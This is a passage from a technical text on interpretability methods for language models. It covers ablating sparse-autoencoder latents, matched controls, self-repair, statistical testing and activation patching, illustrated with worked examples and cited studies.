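Suppose the correct token keeps a probability of 0.40, while two wrong tokens with probabilities of 0.35 and 0.25 swap values. The loss does not change, but the KL divergence is 0.034 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). KL divergence is a good first measure for a modified-only latent because the researcher may not know which tokens it should affect. Logit difference is more informative once the researcher has a specific hypothesis.

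Accuracy is the least sensitive measure. GPT-2 small answered none of Huang's arithmetic questions correctly, so no ablation could lower its score. On a copying task it scored 99.5%, and an ablation could make it much less confident without changing many answers. Log-probability could still change on both tasks. Generated text has the same weakness as accuracy. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), small interventions rarely or never changed the most likely token, so the measured effect on the text was exactly zero in nearly every test. The paper treats these zeros as a limit of the measure rather than proof that the interventions had no effect.

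### Active tokens and average loss

Suppose ablating the latent lowers the correct token's probability from 0.40 to 0.30. The loss on that token rises by $\ln(0.40/0.30) = 0.288$ nats. If the latent is active on one token in a thousand and ablation has the same effect each time, the average loss over all tokens rises by only 0.000288 nats. Averaging over ordinary text would hide a strong local effect, so the researcher should measure effects on the tokens where the latent is active. Predictions later in the same passage can also change, because attention lets them draw on the altered activation.

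How much a latent matters to the model overall is a separate question. A latent whose removal raises the loss by 0.00288 nats on a tenth of all tokens has the same average effect as the one above, but its local effect is a hundred times smaller. Ranking latents by average loss therefore favours those that are active often. For example, the MoE-only latents of Chaudhari and colleagues could rank above the shared ones simply because they are active more often. A rare latent can also matter in ways that average loss does not capture, such as by controlling how the model responds to dangerous requests.

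### A test on single-token latents

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested single-token latents, which respond to one token and its close variants. Removing such a latent should lower that token's logit. For the ablations, they chose latents whose decoder vector pointed towards one token's embedding (the vector that represents the token at the model's input) much more than towards any other. They ran the models on 4,096 passages of 128 tokens and averaged the change in the token's logit over all positions where the latent was active.

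Cho and colleagues compared each latent with five controls from the same dictionary, measured at the same positions and on the same token. Each control's average strength when active was within a factor of two of the latent's. Removing the single-token latents lowered the logit significantly more than removing their controls in 178 of 208 layers, after correction for multiple tests.

| Model | Dictionary family | Layers with a significant effect | Median logit change | Rank recovery |
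|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 95.5% |

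Most of the median effects are tiny. Lowering one logit by 0.0024 reduces that token's probability by at most 0.25% of its value. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the effects exist than that they matter. Removing the control latents barely changed the logit, with medians between 0 and −0.0012. These controls were matched on average strength when active, but they may not have been active at the positions tested. Removing an inactive latent changes nothing, so this may have been a weak comparison.

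The effect of an ablation depended heavily on the depth of the layer. In Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope, the average drop grew from 0.020 in the earliest quarter of the layers to 0.262 in the last quarter. In Llama-3.1-8B, the drop was largest at layer 1, at 1.83, and mostly between 0.3 and 1.0 after that. In the Gemma models, the total change in the predictions that can be read from intermediate layers was 4 to 16 times as large for early ablations as for late ones.

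The effect of removing a latent also depended on the dictionary, even for the same token in the same model. Removing the latent for "al" (as in "et al.") at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B lowered the token's logit by 0.38 with GemmaScope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK. At layer 1, the average drop was 0.152 with dictionaries that kept 25 latents active per token and 0.036 with those that kept 100, probably because each latent accounts for more of the activation when fewer are active. Comparing effect sizes between two models can therefore mislead if their dictionaries differ in sparsity or training.

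Cho and colleagues call the LlamaScope latents locally redundant based on the recovery figures in the last column. They converted the altered activation directly into a prediction at the same layer, and counted a latent as recovered if its token stayed within twice its previous rank, with a floor of 5. Llama-3.1-8B has both the highest recovery and by far the largest median logit drop. A token whose logit is far above the others can lose much of that lead and keep its rank, so high recovery is weak evidence that the latent was dispensable.

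### When removal seems to change nothing

An ablation that changes nothing measurable can have several causes besides an unused latent, and the cheapest to rule out is a small sample. Suppose the true effect on active tokens averages $\delta = 0.05$ nats, and individual effects vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 1$ nat. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of active tokens has to be about

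$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = 3{,}136$$

If the latent is active on one token in a thousand, that takes about 3.1 million tokens of text. A sample as large as the one Cho and colleagues used would contain only about 524 active tokens, enough to detect an effect of about 0.12 nats. Cho and colleagues could detect smaller effects because they pooled many latents in each layer. Tokens from the same passage are not independent, so the number of tokens needed is higher than this estimate.

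For measures that lie between 0 and 1, such as the share of active tokens on which the top prediction changes, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives a sample size formula that does not require an estimate of the variance. The estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the true value with probability at least $1-\eta$ if the number of active tokens $n$ satisfies $n \geq \ln(2/\eta)/(2\epsilon^2)$. A margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence therefore requires 738 active tokens. This holds only if the researcher fixes the sample size in advance. Checking the results along the way requires a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that stays valid however often one looks. In either case, the interval is more useful than the verdict "not significant", because an interval from −0.01 to 0.01 nats nearly rules out a large average effect, while one from −0.2 to 0.3 does not.

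### Several latents with the same information

If the interval is narrow and close to zero, the next step is to remove several latents together by subtracting their contributions, $\sum_{i \in S} f_i\mathbf{d}_i$. Either of two latents may be enough for a later layer to produce the same output, in which case the output changes only when both are removed.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) shows a clear group effect. Removing nine latents selected for an in-context learning task (one that the model learns from examples in its prompt) reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. When the researchers instead removed control groups of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly their latents were active, accuracy averaged 93.6% across 20 groups.

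When the effect of removing latents is measured by loss, a joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects does not prove that the latents are redundant. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and the correct one leads by 4 logits, with two independent latents contributing 2 each. Removing either latent raises the loss by 0.109 nats, but removing both raises it by 0.675, about three times the sum. The logit difference is a better measure for this test because its changes add up as expected for independent latents: it falls by 2 when either latent is removed and by 4 when both are.

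The choice of which latents to remove together also matters. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Removing a latent for one name lowered the correct name's lead by about 0.7 logits on that name's prompts. Removing the 15 most selective latents together left accuracy at 98%, and Munigety concludes that the model has redundant pathways. But the ten most selective latents belonged to ten different names. On most prompts, the group probably included only one or two latents for the correct name, so the experiment hardly tested whether other latents could replace them. A better group would contain latents that are active on the same tokens and favour the same output.

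Another dictionary for the same layer may also divide a latent's role differently. Li removed a latent, then removed its closest match from a dictionary trained with another random seed. A pair passed if the two changes in the output differed by no more than half the size of the original change. Only 12 to 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model and layer. Li tested image encoders, but the result is a good reason to repeat the ablation with a second dictionary before drawing conclusions from a single latent.

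### Information left in the reconstruction error

Ablation removes only what the dictionary attributes to the latent. In the shrinkage example, a feature of length 1 in the modified model had a decoder vector of length 0.6. Subtracting the latent's contribution would leave 40% of the feature in the activation, as part of the reconstruction error, and that may be enough for the later layers to use.

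A researcher can use four runs to test whether the reconstruction error also contains the feature: the normal activation, the activation without the latent, the activation without the error, and the activation without either. If, for example, removing the latent lowers the logit difference from 4.0 to 3.9 with the error in place, but from 3.6 to 2.4 without it, the error was probably compensating for the missing latent. Removing the error can make a model more fragile in general, so the researcher also needs the same four runs for control latents. If the effects of removing those latents grow as much, the result is not evidence that the error contains this feature.

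### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can also make up for a missing latent. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that removing one attention layer could cause another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might encourage a model to develop backups.

Researchers now call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it by comparing a component's direct effect with how much the correct token's logit fell when they removed the component. The direct effect is the amount that the component's own output adds to that logit, apart from anything later components do with it. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. Rushing and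 Nanda found self-repair of single attention heads in models of many sizes, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token.

Part of it comes from normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its size. Removing a component often makes the stream smaller, and dividing by the new factor $S'$ then amplifies everything that remains. If no later component responds, the change in the correct token's logit $z$ is

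$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta_{\text{direct}}$$

If $z = 15$, the direct change is −0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit falls by only 0.21, so the 2% rescaling hides more than half of the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may explain about 30% of self-repair.

Ahmad and colleagues dispute that later components react to damage. They propose that some components act as counterweights, which always oppose a signal but oppose it less when it weakens. Using four models on a true-or-false task, they varied the strength of their intervention on the one or two neurons that carried about half of the answer. Of 81 downstream units, 68 responded reliably and roughly linearly, and 52 of these were counterweights. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in their tests. This estimate is hard to compare with the one from removing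 a head, because swapping a neuron's value does not necessarily shrink the residual stream as removing a head does. The evidence for counterweights also comes mostly from one task with a one-word answer.

A small total effect can hide a large direct one. To check for this, the researcher can repeat the ablation while holding the outputs of all later layers and the normalisation factors at their original values. If the logit now falls much further, the later layers were compensating. This check works best for latents near the output. An early latent affects the output mostly through later layers, so freezing them would also block its normal effect. In a mixture-of-experts model, the ablation may also cause later routers to choose different experts, so the test is worth running once with the original choices fixed.

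If the effect stays near zero in all of these tests, the modified model probably makes little use of the latent on the prompts tested. The effect may differ on other prompts. When Munigety rephrased the sentences, the name latents' activations stayed at 80 to 90% of their former strength, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits.

### Overlapping decoder vectors

A clear effect can also be misleading, because it may come from another feature whose direction overlaps with the latent's. Suppose the modified-only latent has a strength of 10 and its direction has a cosine of 0.6 with that of a shared feature for computer code. Subtracting the latent's contribution also lowers the activation's component along the code direction by 6. If a later layer uses that component, the output will change even if the model doesn't otherwise use the modified-only latent.

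Some overlap between latents is unavoidable when they outnumber the dimensions. The squared cosines between all pairs of $n$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions, including each vector with itself, average at least $1/m$. With 20,000 latents in 512 dimensions, the squared cosines between one latent and all the others therefore add up to at least 38 on average. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) shows that this sum limits how far an intervention on one latent can spill over into others in a simplified linear model.

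Cho and colleagues' single-token study illustrates the risk. They ran a second set of controls, using other latents whose decoder vectors pointed as closely as possible to the same token's embedding. At layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, removing these controls lowered the token's logit by 1.32, compared with 1.91 for the single-token latents. Direction alone may therefore account for much of the effect there, especially since the controls were usually much less aligned with the token than the single-token latents were. But in eight of the nine cases tested, the single-token latents had a significantly larger effect than the controls.

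To check whether the effect comes from the latent's overlap with a known direction $\mathbf{e}$ of length 1, the researcher can subtract only the part of the latent's contribution that is perpendicular to $\mathbf{e}$, $f_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i - (\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{e})\,\mathbf{e})$. If the effect remains, $\mathbf{e}$ is not its main cause. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did this for the direction in which activations vary most. Across nine language models, removing only the perpendicular part of the 50 most important latents, one at a time, produced 71 to 107% of the full effect. If the effect disappears, the result is ambiguous, because the latent itself may affect behaviour through the part it shares with $\mathbf{e}$.

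Miller and colleagues reduced the overlap by adding a penalty on non-perpendicular decoder vectors, then fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B around the new dictionary. Replacing one name's latent with another's then changed the name in the answer with less disturbance to the model's mathematical reasoning. This method is less suitable for comparing architectures, because the fine-tuned model is no longer the modified model in which the latent was found.

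## How large must an effect be, compared with matched controls?

Suppose removing a latent from the modified model changes its predictions by 0.050 nats of KL divergence. That number is hard to interpret on its own, because almost any large enough change to the activations alters the output. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, tested steering with both random directions and latents. Depending on the layer, 15 to 31% of the random directions had a consistent effect in at least four groups of test outputs, compared with 74 to 79% of the latents.

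A researcher therefore needs controls, which are similar interventions on other directions or latents in the same model. If $e$ is the latent's effect and $c_1, \dots, c_m$ are the effects of its $m$ controls, the excess effect is

$$e - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j$$

If a latent's measured effect is 0.050 nats and 200 matched controls average 0.030 nats, the excess effect is 0.020 nats. The control average is 60% of the measured effect, which is how much a comparable intervention would have produced. This calculation uses only the modified model, so it works whatever the standard model's architecture. The result depends on which properties the controls share with the latent, and each kind of control rules out a different explanation for the effect.

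### Random directions

The simplest control replaces the latent's direction with a random one and keeps the size of the change the same at every token. If the latent has a larger effect than this control, the size of the change alone can't explain the difference.

A uniformly random direction is a weak control because it ignores that real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, added various directions to activations in the middle of GPT-2 small and measured the KL divergence over about 2 million tokens. In every dictionary they tried, the directions of inactive latents changed the output more than uniformly random directions did. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), a study of how to stop models from revealing personal data, raises the opposite concern that a direction unlike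 any real activation might disrupt the model more than a latent does, which would hide a real effect. The GPT-2 results are evidence against this, but they come from one small model.

A better random control has the same covariance as real activations, so it varies most in the same directions. Heimersheim and Mendel took a step towards this earlier in 2024 by pushing GPT-2's activations towards random points with the mean and covariance of real activations. They found that pushing towards other real activations changed the output sooner. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) used the same two baselines.

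Lee and Heimersheim found a flaw in this design. Moving from the original activation $\mathbf{x}$ towards a random point $\mathbf{z}$ means adding a multiple of $\mathbf{z} - \mathbf{x}$, which also removes part of the original activation. When they instead used the difference between two random points, $\mathbf{z}_1 - \mathbf{z}_2$, the effects became smaller and the gap between real and random points nearly disappeared. Whether latents had a larger effect than this control depended on the type of dictionary and its sparsity, with larger effects for latents from sparser dictionaries.

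The same flaw affects ablation, which also removes part of the original activation. Adding a random direction, even one with the right covariance, mostly adds something new. Ablating a latent could have a larger effect than this control simply because removing information does more damage than adding noise. To rule out that explanation, the control must also remove part of the activation.

### Other latents from the same dictionary

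Removing other active latents provides such a control and also tests whether any latent of similar size and frequency would have had the same effect. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examined how often Llama-3.3-70B corrects itself while being steered. Removing 26 latents associated with self-correction lowered the rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random sets of 26 latents, matched for how often and how strongly they were active, gave a rate of 4.2%, not significantly different from the original.

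Controls need to match a latent on both how often it activates and how strongly. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of neural networks that solve physical equations, matches controls on decoder length and on average activation over all inputs. Like the excess effect, its measure subtracts the mean of ten controls, but it measures how concentrated a change is, not how large. Matching on average activation does not separate frequency from strength. A latent that activates with a strength of 5 on 1% of tokens has the same average as one that activates with a strength of 0.05 on every token, but removing one would be a very different intervention from removing the other.

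Strict matching leaves some latents without a control. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) paired latents by their frequency rank within a dictionary. 55% of the latents could be paired when the ranks had to be within 5 percentile points, and 86% when they had to be within 20. This could be a problem for the MoE-only latents of Chaudhari and colleagues, which are active unusually often. If few shared latents are active as often, the result applies only to the modified-only latents that have a match. A researcher can also compare latents and controls within bands of similar strength. Cho and colleagues did this for two dictionary families and found that single-token latents had larger effects than their controls even in the weakest quarter.

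Position matters too. Removing each control where it is active means testing it on different text from the latent, and predictions may be easier to disturb in some texts than in others. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* keeps the tokens and the size of the change and replaces only the direction. For ablation, this means using

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\frac{\mathbf{d}_g}{\|\mathbf{d}_g\|}$$

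where $g$ is the control latent. However, $g$ will usually be inactive on those tokens, so subtracting its direction does not remove information that it had contributed. Controls that are active on the same tokens as the latent solve both problems, but there may not be many of them. If there are too few, the researcher should run both versions.

Changing a latent might also affect the behaviour of interest only because it damages the model in general. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tests for this in steering experiments by choosing random directions and strengths that disturb predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the tested direction does. The tested directions shifted the target behaviour by 0.124 on average, while these controls had almost no effect on it. The same method would work for ablation if the size of each control were adjusted until it caused the same disturbance as the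 tested ablation.

### Dictionaries with random directions

A researcher searching a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents has many chances to find one with an interesting effect, even if the dictionary's directions do not correspond to features of the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training dictionaries with parts fixed at random values. One variant had random decoder directions that were frozen during training. In another, training could adjust the directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

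The RAVEL test edits one fact about a subject and checks that others stay the same. For example, an edit might make a model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French. Normal dictionaries scored 0.72 to 0.74 at the higher numbers of active latents, and dictionaries with fixed random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62. Dictionaries whose directions stayed near their random starting points did as well as the normal ones, and in one setting reached 0.78. A good score therefore does not show that a dictionary has found the model's own features. Because the test edits many latents at once, it is weaker evidence about the effect of a single latent.

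Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, made a similar comparison for single latents in Gemma-2-2B. Relative to the length of the removed vector, removing a latent from a trained dictionary had 2.1 times the effect of removing one from an untrained random dictionary. The ratio was 1.19 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39) when the comparison dictionary had a trained encoder but directions that stayed near their random start. Most of the advantage therefore came from the encoder, which determines when a latent is active.

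Korznikov and colleagues did not test crosscoders, but a researcher could adapt the method by training a second crosscoder with fixed random directions for both models, so that only the lengths of the vectors change. This crosscoder could still assign latents to one model by adjusting those lengths, and its modified-only latents would serve as controls. If the controls affected the output as much as the original modified-only latents, the effect would not be evidence that the original directions were meaningful.

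### Which token to measure

A latent is active on many tokens, and its effect can differ greatly between them. Noël points out that researchers usually measure the effect on the token where the latent is most active. The dictionary determines which token that is, so two dictionaries can give different results for the same latent because they lead researchers to measure its effect at different places in the text.

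To see how much this matters, Noël trained six dictionaries on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B and six on Gemma-3-1B. The dictionaries in each group started from the same random values, so that latents with the same number would be comparable, but differed in training choices such as learning rate, sparsity and data order. On a sample of 384 sequences, only 13.9% of latents had the same top token in two Gemma-2-2B dictionaries, compared with 3.5% by chance. Agreement fell to 10.0% on 1,536 sequences, because more text contains more candidate tokens. Google's published dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, which had far more training, agreed on 30 to 48% of matched latents.

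Noël then measured every dictionary at the same tokens. The share of the variance due to latents' relative effects differing between dictionaries fell from 7.6% to about zero in Gemma-2-2B, and from 11.9% to 2.4% in Gemma-3-1B. Another rule for choosing the common tokens again gave zero for Gemma-2-2B but 6.3% for Gemma-3-1B, so the size of the drop in Gemma-3-1B depends on the rule.

In an analysis of 96 sequences, differences between tokens for the same latent and dictionary accounted for 67.4% of the variance, more than the latent, the dictionary and their interaction combined. Noël could not explain these differences. The token's position in the sequence and the activation strength accounted for almost none of them.

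The evidence covers only Gemma models, and the common-token comparison includes only latents that were active at the same tokens in all six dictionaries. But the precaution takes little work. Before measuring any effects, a researcher can draw a fixed list of active tokens for each latent, using the same number of tokens for each control and leaving out special tokens such as the start-of-text token. To check a result with a second dictionary, the researcher should use tokens on which both versions of the latent are active.

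### Dividing by the size of the intervention

Latents that activate more often also tend to make larger contributions. In Noël's data, the median length of the removed vector rose from 3.60 in the rarest tenth of latents to 14.76 in the most frequent tenth. Comparing raw effects can therefore mean comparing a small intervention with a large one.

This reversed one of Noël's results. Noël compared the rarest tenth of a trained dictionary's latents with latents of similar frequency from an untrained random dictionary. The ratios below are medians over all latent-control pairs, so a few extreme latents cannot dominate them.

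| Measure | Trained latents relative to controls | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw KL divergence | 0.683 | 0.459 to 0.961 |
| KL divergence per unit of length removed | 1.687 | 1.171 to 2.498 |

The trained latents have a smaller effect than the random ones by the first measure and a larger effect by the second, and both intervals exclude 1. Dividing one ratio by the other suggests that the vectors removed for the trained latents were only about 40% as long as those removed for the controls, so matching on frequency did not also match the size of the intervention.

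Noël recommends reporting the effect per unit of length of the change. This assumes that the effect is proportional to length, which cannot be true of KL divergence for small changes. KL divergence is zero when nothing changes and can never be negative, so its slope starts at zero. For a small change of length $s$ in a given direction, it grows roughly as $as^2$, where $a$ measures the model's sensitivity to that direction. Lee and Heimersheim's curves fit this pattern: they are flat at first, then rise more linearly.

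Suppose a model is equally sensitive to two directions, and the removed vectors have lengths of 3.60 and 14.76. If both are small enough that KL divergence grows with the square of length, removing the longer one produces 16.8 times the raw KL divergence and 4.1 times as much per unit of length. Dividing by length therefore corrects too little in this range, and it corrects too much when the changes are so large that the output has almost stopped responding. It works better for logit difference, which usually changes in proportion to the size of a small intervention.

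Reporting both figures is best, because the raw effect measures how much removing the latent changes the output, while the effect per unit of length estimates how sensitive the model is to the latent's direction. If they lead to opposite conclusions, the researcher can rescale the controls to the latent's length and repeat the comparison at several lengths, which requires no assumption about how the effect varies with length.

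### A worked design with norm-matched sets

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used norm-matched controls for groups of latents. They studied chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. For each question, they identified the latents active at the answer position both when the model answered directly and when it reasoned first. They then removed these latents from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

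Wang and colleagues chose the controls from latents active only in the direct run. They added these to a set in random order until the sum of their contributions, $\sum f_i\mathbf{d}_i$, was about as long as that of the overlapping latents. Matching the length of the sum is better than matching each latent separately, because contributions can reinforce or cancel one another. As a check on the code, they also removed latents active only in the reasoning run. These are inactive in the direct run, so removing them should change nothing.

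The table gives the average fall in the answer's probability on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The excess effect is the first figure minus the second.

| Model | Overlapping latents | Norm-matched controls | Excess effect | Inactive latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
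| Gemma-2-2B | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

In Llama, the effects of the controls are nearly half as large as the effect of the overlapping latents, although the paper describes them as close to zero. By the paper's formula, every value in the last column should be exactly zero. But in Qwen3-1.7B, the check in that column produced a larger fall than the norm-matched controls did, which suggests that something other than the removed latents contributed to the results.

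The matching may also have failed in Llama. On average, 13.5 latents overlapped but only 5.2 were available as controls, which may have been too few to add up to the required length. A study of modified-only latents could use the same design, with controls drawn from shared latents that are active on the same tokens. It should report how closely the lengths matched. Any effect from removing inactive latents would be a sign of an error in the code.

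### Permutation tests

Suppose the latent in the opening example had a larger effect than 197 of its 200 controls. A permutation test asks how often a latent would rank this high if it were no different from its controls. If $b$ of the $m$ controls have an effect at least as large, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+m} = \frac{1+3}{1+200} = \frac{4}{201} \approx 0.02$$

The p-value formula adds 1 to the numerator and denominator to count the latent itself as one of the 201 cases. The test is valid only if, without a special effect, the latent would be equally likely to have any rank among them. If the latent's contribution is larger than the controls' contributions, a low p-value may reflect only that difference. A low p-value also doesn't mean the effect is large. If the controls hardly vary, an excess effect of 0.0001 nats could be enough to rank the latent above all of them, so results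 should include the size of the excess effect as well as the p-value.

A small number of controls limits what the test can show. With 20 controls, as in *How Far Can You Steer?*, the p-value can't fall below 1/21, or 0.048, and the paper treats such comparisons as descriptive. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) first steered a model with five random directions, and none of 240 outputs contained the unusual placeholder text that one group of latents produced. That result was compatible with a rate of up to 1.6%. With 50 directions, 6 of 2,400 outputs were flagged, and the upper limit on the rate fell to 0.54%.

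### Testing hundreds of latents

If none of the 910 MoE-only latents that Chaudhari and colleagues found had an excess effect, testing each at the 0.05 level would still produce about 45 false positives.

A Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. For 910 latents, the threshold is $0.05/910 = 0.000055$. With 200 controls, the smallest possible p-value is $1/201$, or about 0.005, so no latent could pass. Each latent would need at least 18,199 controls. The crosscoder had 18,940 shared latents, so a researcher would have to use nearly all of them and give up on matching.

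Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the latents that pass, for example to 5%. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{N}\,q$$

where $p_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest p-value and $q$ is the chosen limit. The first $k$ latents pass.

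With 910 latents, $q = 0.05$ and 200 controls, either no latents pass or at least 91 do, because the threshold first exceeds the smallest possible p-value at $k = 91$. If only 30 latents had a real effect, the test would probably miss them all. With 2,000 controls, as few as 10 latents could pass. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some forms of positive dependence. Latents tested on the same text are not independent, so the analysis is worth repeating on other text.

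### Choosing and testing latents on separate data

Researchers usually look for the latents with the largest effects, and selecting them this way makes their effects look larger than they are. Suppose none of the 910 latents has an excess effect, but each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.03 nats. The largest estimate will then typically be about 0.10 nats. If the researcher measures the same latent again on new text, the expected value is zero.

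To avoid this, the researcher can divide the text into three parts: one to train the dictionary, one to choose latents and one to test them. No document should appear in more than one part. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) split 1,200 sequences 60/20/20. In its first run with matched controls, which covered 600 latents from two sizes of Pythia, the chosen latents scored 0.46 on the final test and controls with similar frequencies scored 0.07.

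Choosing latents first also makes it easier to correct for multiple tests. If a researcher selects 20 of the 910 latents for the final test, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0025, and 399 controls per latent are enough to reach it. This works only if the researcher doesn't use the test data to make any choice that affects the result, including the layer, the tokens, the outcome measure and whether to divide by length.

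Noël withdrew five claims during the project. Every proposed mechanism that held on 96 sequences failed on 384, even though each had been statistically significant and had held up in subsets of the smaller sample.

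## What does copying activations between runs or models show?

Ablation can show that the modified model uses a latent, but not what the model uses it for. Activation patching tests a specific guess about that use. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one property, copies the latent's strength from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. Patching between two models works similarly and tests whether a group of latents accounts for the difference in their behaviour, but it requires the models to share a coordinate system.

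### Patching a single latent

Suppose a modified-only latent seems to respond to plural subjects. The researcher could compare "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are", with "The key to the cabinet", which should continue with "is". The prompt with the property is the clean prompt, and the other is the corrupted prompt. They should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a partner in the other. The researcher then runs the model on the corrupted prompt and, at the subject, changes the activation to

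$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x}_{\text{corr}} + \left(f_i(\mathbf{x}_{\text{clean}}) - f_i(\mathbf{x}_{\text{corr}})\right)\mathbf{d}_i$$

This gives the latent its clean strength and leaves the rest of the activation alone. If $L$ is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", the share of the output difference that the patch restores is

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{corr}}}{L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{corr}}}$$

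If $L$ is 3.0 on the clean prompt, −2.0 on the corrupted prompt and −0.5 after patching, then $R = 1.5/5.0 = 0.30$, so the latent restores 30% of the difference. $R$ is 0 if the patch leaves $L$ unchanged and 1 if it restores the clean result, but $R$ can also be negative or exceed 1. Averaging $R$ over many pairs of prompts is risky because a pair with a small denominator can dominate the result. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) avoids this by dividing the mean effect by the mean difference between the two runs.

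Patching only detects parts of the model that respond to the difference between the prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching from "The Louvre is in" to "The Colosseum is in" traces how the model handles the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the same sentence traces how it handles the language. The label on a modified-only latent is a guess, so testing it takes more than one pair of prompts. A latent labelled "plural" that actually responds to the letter "s" would pass the test with "keys" and "key" but fail it with "children" and "child".

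The copied value may also clash with its new context. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, therefore recommends combining patching with ablation and with controls that patch unrelated activations. Matched latents from the same dictionary can serve as those controls.

### Restoring and disrupting a behaviour

Copying a latent's activation from the clean run into the corrupted one, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether the latent is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising copies in the opposite direction and tests whether the behaviour depends on the latent. They warn that the two tests are not symmetric. If the latent is inactive on the corrupted prompt, noising is the same as zero ablation at that token, so only denoising adds new evidence.

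Restoring a latent and disrupting it can give different results when latents interact. Suppose a modified model has a gate that multiplies the latent's strength, and the product is what reaches the output. On the clean prompt the gate is 1 and the latent is 4, and on the corrupted prompt both are 0. Restoring only the latent in the corrupted run gives $0 \times 4 = 0$, which suggests that the latent is useless. But disrupting only the latent in the clean run reduces the product from 4 to $1 \times 0 = 0$, which suggests that it is essential. Restoring the latent and the gate together would resolve the conflict, because the product would return to $1 \times 4 = 4$ and show that the output depends on both.

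When latents are redundant, restoring one brings back the right answer, but disrupting one changes nothing. A researcher who runs only one of these tests could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about a latent.

Even if copying an activation from a clean run fully restores the model's answer, that doesn't show where the model computed the information. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone brings back the answer, because its value from the clean run already includes the information the head copied. Similarly, a late-layer latent found only in the modified model might only pass on a result that earlier layers computed without using the new architecture.

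### The dormant pathway objection

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, raised the more basic objection that patching along a direction can produce the expected output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that turns a number $x$ into three hidden values, $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. They call $h_1$ disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and $h_2$ dormant because it could affect the output but is always zero.

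Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the hidden values from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This is exactly the output for an input of 5, even though the network normally passes the number through $h_3$, which the patch did not change. The difference in $h_1$ between the two inputs determined the size of the change, and $h_2$ carried it to the output.

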